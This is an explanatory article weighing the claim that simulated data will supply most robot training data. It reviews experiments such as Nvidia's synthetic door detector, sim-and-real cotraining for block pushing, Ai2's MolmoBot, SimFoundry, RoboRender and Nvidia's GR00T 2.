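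Other researchers are trying to record more than video. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how Daniela Rus's team uses wearable sensors to record volunteers' fingertip pressure, muscle movement and gaze as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. This partly answers Lebaredian's objection that nobody can put enough of the right sensors into the world, though only for one kitchen laboratory.

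Rus was speaking in a debate that Goldberg moderated at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a written version of the debate. Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for learning from large datasets. Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models, and Animesh Garg wanted to combine the two.

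A physics simulator is a mathematical model that produces data, so the sides in this debate do not correspond exactly to those in the dispute over simulation. Park's argument that physical principles can guide robots supports Lebaredian, but Billard, on the same side as Park, said simulations remain limited. Rus argued for data, but said that "first-principles models" cannot capture tasks such as folding laundry at all. If she is right, a simulator built from physical equations will produce poor data for those tasks.

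### The case for simulation

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, changed his mind about simulation in 2021. He had opposed it on principle and spent three years on a project that trained and tested robots almost entirely in the real world. The project succeeded, but testing became the obstacle. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 5,000 trials. At two minutes per trial, testing one version of one policy takes 167 hours. Jang concluded that researchers working on general-purpose robots would need simulation or another substitute for real trials. His experience supports Lebaredian's case for testing robots in simulation more than the case for training them there.

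Fan, who works at Nvidia, also defends simulation, but more cautiously than Lebaredian. In the 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, he says that neither simulated nor real data is enough by itself. He wants to combine both with internet data, which is the most varied of the three and shows how people handle objects but contains no motor commands. He also expects that simulated physics and images will always differ from reality.

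Aljalbout and colleagues, half of whom list Nvidia as an affiliation, make the broadest technical case. They write that simulation can produce large amounts of data at a fraction of the real-world cost. They consider a perfect copy of reality impossible and unnecessary. They cite research in which a model that was most accurate around high-reward behaviour worked better than one that aimed for equal accuracy everywhere. A simulator for pouring tea might therefore need to model the cup and the liquid accurately, but not the curtains in the room.

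The researchers say it is unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool in robotics. They ask whether the work needed to shrink the sim-to-real gap will itself limit how much data simulators can produce. For example, if an engineer has to measure every new object by hand, more processors will not increase the number of objects available to simulate.

One response is to build a simulation from the real world, train the policy in it, and then run the policy on a real robot. Fei-Fei Li, who created the image dataset ImageNet, and Yunzhu Li of Columbia University discuss this approach in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026). They too have a commercial stake, since Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, had just bought SceniX, which Yunzhu Li co-founded. The approach adds new facts to the simulator, which Levine argues is necessary, but it still depends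 on real measurements.

### Where the sides part

Researchers disagree most about whether simulation can replace most real robot data or only supplement it. Nvidia's robotics team leans towards replacement. The Decoder quotes the team as saying that robots will learn to generalize to every task once synthetic data "surpasses the web-scale data", which treats the quantity of data as the deciding factor. Levine and Fan see simulation as a supplement, though Fan gives it a larger role. If simulation can replace real data, a policy trained on only a few real recordings should keep improving as its developers add simulated ones, whereas if it can only supplement real data, the improvement should level off until they add more real recordings.

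Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can simulate contact well enough, and the answer depends on the task. A robot folding a towel can miss by a centimetre and try again, but one pushing a plug into a socket with a tenth of a millimetre to spare needs either a very accurate simulator or a policy that can detect when the plug catches and correct its aim.

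## What experiments show about training on simulated data

When a policy trained in a simulator works on a real robot, the result shows that simulated data can be enough for that task. Lebaredian's phrase "the only way" also requires evidence that real data would have failed, which such a result doesn't provide. Most experiments therefore bear on his weaker claim, that most of the data will come from simulation.

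### Detecting doors

In an early project, Nvidia used only synthetic images to train a door detector for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Trimble, a construction technology company, planned to send Spot around buildings and construction sites. Nvidia's *Closing the Sim2Real Gap* describes how engineers imported a digital model of an indoor space into Isaac Sim, added materials, furniture and lights, and rendered labelled images. They kept the neural network and its training settings the same and changed only the data.

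They measured average precision on about 1,000 real images. A detector draws boxes around possible doors and gives each box a confidence score. When the boxes are ranked from most to least confident, precision at any point in the list is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is roughly the mean of the precision at each real door the detector finds, with missed doors counted as zero. Suppose there are two doors and the ranked boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is 100% at the first door and 67% at the second, so average precision is 83%.

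The first dataset had 500 images in which the doors were open at different angles but always had the same texture. The detector scored 5% because it had learned that texture rather than what a door looks like. The engineers then gave the door 30 different wood-like textures, changed the position, brightness and colour of the ceiling lights, and added handles, kick plates and frames. Another 500 images from this scene raised the score to 57%. The detector still mistook potted plants and QR codes for doors and performed poorly in corridors. The engineers added plants, carts, corridor views and walls with QR codes, and varied the floors and ceilings. With 4,000 images, the score reached 87%.

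The jump from 5% to 57% is good evidence that better scenes helped, since the number of images stayed the same. The last step is harder to interpret because the training set also grew eightfold. The engineers had also used errors on the real test images to decide what to add, so 87% may overstate how well the detector would do in a new building. They had about 1,000 real images but did not train a detector on them for comparison.

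The project supports the weaker claim for one narrow task, since every training image was synthetic. But the engineers used real images to decide what to simulate.

### Walking

NVIDIA's post on GR00T N1.6, a 2025 version of its general-purpose robot model, describes a workflow that trains whole-body control by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab, then transfers the skills to real robots. The workflow also uses synthetic data to train navigation.

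The humanoid study described earlier measured how closely a robot followed a commanded speed, not how often it falls on ice or sand. Even Goldberg accepts simulation for most locomotion, so the weaker claim is least controversial for locomotion. The stronger claim is also most plausible there, because real-world practice would involve many falls.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Manipulation is the harder test. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position, guided by two cameras. A person teleoperated the arm to record real demonstrations, and a planning program generated simulated ones. The researchers trained each policy to minimize

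L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where L_real and L_sim are the policy's average errors in imitating the real and simulated demonstrations. The weight α is also the probability of drawing each training example from the real data. With 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, simply pooling them gives an α of about 0.024. Raising α to 0.25 makes the policy train on each real demonstration about 13 times as often as on each simulated one, if they are equally long.

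Policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials with 10 demonstrations, 10 of 20 with 50, and all 20 with 150. Adding 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised the best result to 14 of 20 with 10 real demonstrations and to 19 of 20 with 50, but did not help with 150, where the score was already perfect. On this task, simulation replaced roughly 100 real demonstrations. Choosing the best of several mixtures after testing slightly overstates the benefit of adding simulated data, but the gain from 2 to 14 successes is far too large for that to explain.

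Simulated data did not replace the last few real demonstrations. Performance fell sharply as α, the share of real data in training, approached zero, so a small amount of real data made a large difference even when simulated demonstrations far outnumbered real ones.

To run more trials, Wei and colleagues also used a second simulator, with different physics, lighting and demonstrations, as a stand-in for reality. They increased the data from the first simulator to 4,000 demonstrations and tested each policy 200 times. Success rates eventually levelled off, but at a higher level when the policies were trained on more data from the stand-in. This is consistent with simulation supplementing real data but not replacing it, though the "real" data here also came from a simulator.

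They also measured how far the policy's actions differed from those in demonstrations it had not seen. The mean squared error was roughly proportional to

N_sim^(−0.285) × N_target^(−0.587)

where N_sim is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations and N_target the number from the stand-in. Doubling N_sim cuts the error by about 18%, and doubling N_target cuts it by about 33%. With 2,000 of the first and 50 of the second, one more demonstration from the stand-in is worth about 80 simulated ones. The exponents apply only to this set-up, but they show why a count of simulated hours is a poor measure of what simulation contributes.

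Success was 15.5% higher when the two simulators used the same physics than when their physics differed by the smallest amount tested. When the physics differed slightly, making the images identical reduced success, because the two simulators required different actions and the images no longer showed which one the policy was in. Adding a label that identified the simulator reversed this loss.

This partly answers Levine's worry that stronger models will distinguish simulated from real data and so learn less from the simulation. The best co-trained policies did distinguish them but still benefited from the simulation. The researchers think the policy relied mostly on demonstrations from the world it was in and used the simulated ones for situations those did not cover. But Levine was right that hiding the difference can make a policy worse. The study supports simulation as a large supplement.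 It supports the weaker claim only if one counts demonstrations and ignores how much each contributes.

### Training without real robot data

In *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained robot policies without real robot data. They used scripted planners to generate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations of robots picking up, placing and opening things. They drew on more than 200,000 indoor scenes and varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. They then tested zero-shot transfer by running the policies on real robots with no further training on real data.

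The main test used a Franka arm to pick up and place objects in four real settings, with 120 trials per policy. Ai2's policy, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2% of its trials, and the baseline succeeded in 39.2%. The baseline was a version of π0.5, a general robot policy from Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, that had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real data.

The researchers' own comparison suggests that much of MolmoBot's lead came from the model, though they attribute it to the data. When they trained a copy of Physical Intelligence's older π0 design on the simulated data, it reached 46.5%, only about 7 points above π0.5. The copy clearly beat the original π0, which has the same design but learned from real robots, and this is their best evidence that the data contributed. MolmoBot also started from a model that had already learned from images, video and text, so it did not learn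 from simulation alone.

Opening doors went less well. A specialist policy on a wheeled, two-armed robot grasped the handle in four of nine real trials and opened the door in two. In simulation it had opened 77.7% of doors, a sim-to-real gap of about 56 percentage points. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only nine real trials and hardware faults interfered with some of them.

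Ai2 also varied the data for a simpler picking task, testing each policy on 30 real attempts. More demonstrations improved the results. Adding object categories soon stopped improving real-world results, and adding simulated environments made little difference. These findings don't fit the expectation, illustrated by the earlier kitchen-drawer example, that variety matters more than volume. However, each environment already contained several rooms, and 30 attempts per policy are too few to detect small effects.

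This is the best evidence here for Lebaredian's weaker claim. For picking up and placing rigid objects, simulation supplied all the robot data, and the policy beat a strong competing policy trained on real robots. The result also shows that Goldberg was too broad in calling simulated manipulation "notoriously unreliable". But the simulator did not cover soft objects or tasks that depend heavily on contact. The researchers hope to reduce real data collection rather than end it, and they say that reliable deployment may still need data from the place where the robot will work.

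### Rebuilding real scenes

Someone still has to build the simulated worlds, and Lebaredian named this as the problem he would most like to solve. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Nvidia, automates much of the work. The software takes one video of a real tabletop, estimates depth, separates the objects and generates a 3D shape for each. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then assigns properties such as mass and friction. The process takes about five minutes per object. Nobody has to measure each object by hand, but the friction value is a guess based on the object's appearance.

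The software also generates variations, which the researchers call "digital cousins". It can replace a mug with a differently shaped one, rearrange the table, or propose a new task with the same objects.

Ranawaka and colleagues first checked whether the rebuilt scenes predict real results. Across seven tasks and five kinds of policy, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.911, where 1 means that real success rates rise in an exact straight line with simulated ones. Such a simulator is useful for choosing between policies, which supports Lebaredian's case for testing and could spare developers many of the trials that slowed Jang's work. But a high correlation does not guarantee that the simulated success rates are accurate. For example, if three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in simulation but 20%, 30% and 40% in reality, the correlation is still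 1.

The scenes were also useful for training. A policy trained from scratch only on simulated data put a pot on a stove in 99% of real attempts with YAM robot arms. Another policy used a Franka arm to stack dishes and succeeded in 100% of real attempts, though it started from a version of π0.5 already trained on data from real robots. Adding a small amount of real data raised success on a harder task, storing a marker, from 60% to 92%.

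The variations helped more with unfamiliar objects than with unfamiliar tasks. Adding different object shapes raised the real-world success rate with new pots by 50 percentage points. Training on 13 simulated tasks raised the real-world success rate of the version of π0.5 already trained on the Franka arm from 28% to 46% on those tasks, but left it at 26% on seven others. Training the general π0.5 instead gave 29% on those seven. These results are a poor sign for the Nvidia team's prediction that enough synthetic data will let robots generalize to every task.

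SimFoundry makes the weaker claim more credible, because one short recording can produce many simulated demonstrations. It still needs a recording for each new scene, and some of its best policies also started from real robot data.

### Making simulated video look real

*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the appearance gap with a video model. The model takes the depth of each surface in a simulated run, the image of the simulated robot and a written description of the scene, and generates a realistic video of the same movements. Because the robot's actions do not change, the simulator's record of them can still serve as the training label.

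The experiments compared policies trained on raw simulated images, on images with randomized textures and lighting, and on the generated videos. Each policy started from π0.5. The tests used three kinds of robot, with ten real trials per task and no real demonstrations of the tasks.

| Task | Raw simulation | Domain randomization | RoboRender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Bowl | 30% | 20% | 80% |
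| Apple | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Egg | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Open fridge | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Pick up radio | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Place marker | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 71% |

The fridge and drawer results are the most informative. The handles can look much like the surface around them, and the policy did not learn to find them from random textures. Randomization was enough to detect a whole door in the Trimble project, but here it did not train the policy to locate a handle precisely enough to pull it.

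Part of RoboRender's advantage on the first four tasks came from clutter. The video model had added objects to the training scenes for those tasks, while the other two datasets had no extra objects. When Huang and colleagues removed the clutter from the real table, the success rate rose from about 33% to 70% with domain randomization and from about 68% to 80% with RoboRender, which cut RoboRender's lead from 35 points to 10. Much of the original difference therefore came from a content gap rather than an appearance gap, and the researchers might have narrowed it by adding objects to the simulator.

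They also generated several videos from each of half the original simulated runs. For the fridge and drawer, average success was zero with one video per run and 65% with two. This partly supports Lebaredian's slogan that "compute is data", since extra computing made the same movements more useful. For picking and placing, though, success rose from 48% to 58% with a second video and did not improve further with a third.

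The method depends heavily on real data, since the video model learned from about 130,000 real robot clips, some 60,000 of them from the DROID dataset. The videos also reproduce any mistakes in the simulator's physics, and soft objects remain difficult. The results support a version of the weaker claim, that most of the data for a new task can be simulated, but only after other people have recorded a great deal of real data.

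### Nvidia's own robot model

Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, its latest general-purpose robot model, in November 2026. The model predicts both the robot's next actions and how the scene will change, which lets it learn from videos of people as well as from robots. According to Yi's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), its initial training used about 403,000 hours of video filmed from people's viewpoint, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation, none of it simulated.

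The mix of training data for Nvidia's GR00T models has changed quickly. Nvidia trained the first model, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*, on human video, real and simulated robot runs, and other synthetic data. For N1.7, it emphasized 20,854 hours of human video, and GR00T 2 used about 19 times as much. GR00T 2's teleoperation data totals less than three years, far less than the "few million hours" that an Nvidia researcher had attributed to models such as GR00T. Goldberg's estimate of the shortage of robot data may therefore be less outdated than it seemed.

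As Nvidia increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%, Yi reports. Nvidia also tested the model on 50 tasks that the target robot had not performed before. Docca says it completed 40 of them at least once without task-specific demonstrations. Yi gives an average success rate of 40% for the same condition; a task counts towards Docca's 40 even if the robot succeeds only occasionally. The average success rate rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes of robot data.

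GR00T 2, Nvidia's leading robot model, weakens both versions of the claim because it learned its core skills mainly from recordings and improved greatly with a few minutes of real demonstrations. It does not refute the stronger version, because 40% is not reliable performance and Yi notes that nobody has yet shown that the model can run stably for long periods in complex industrial settings. Some simulated data may also have contributed indirectly, since Nvidia built GR00T 2 on Cosmos and Lebaredian has said that simulators help train world models. Even so, human video is a larger alternative to simulation than his argument by elimination allows for.

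Developers use simulation mainly after this initial training. Isaac Lab 3.0, which Nvidia presented alongside GR00T 2, lets them refine such models by reinforcement learning. It works with the Newton physics engine to simulate cables, cloth and other soft objects. Docca reports that in one test of handling objects by sight, it trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with an older physics engine. This speedup doesn't show that the skills transfer to real robots. A company called MicroAGI is trying the combination on swapping Ethernet cables, a difficult contact task. Its policy first learned from GR00T 2's real recordings and now practises in simulation.
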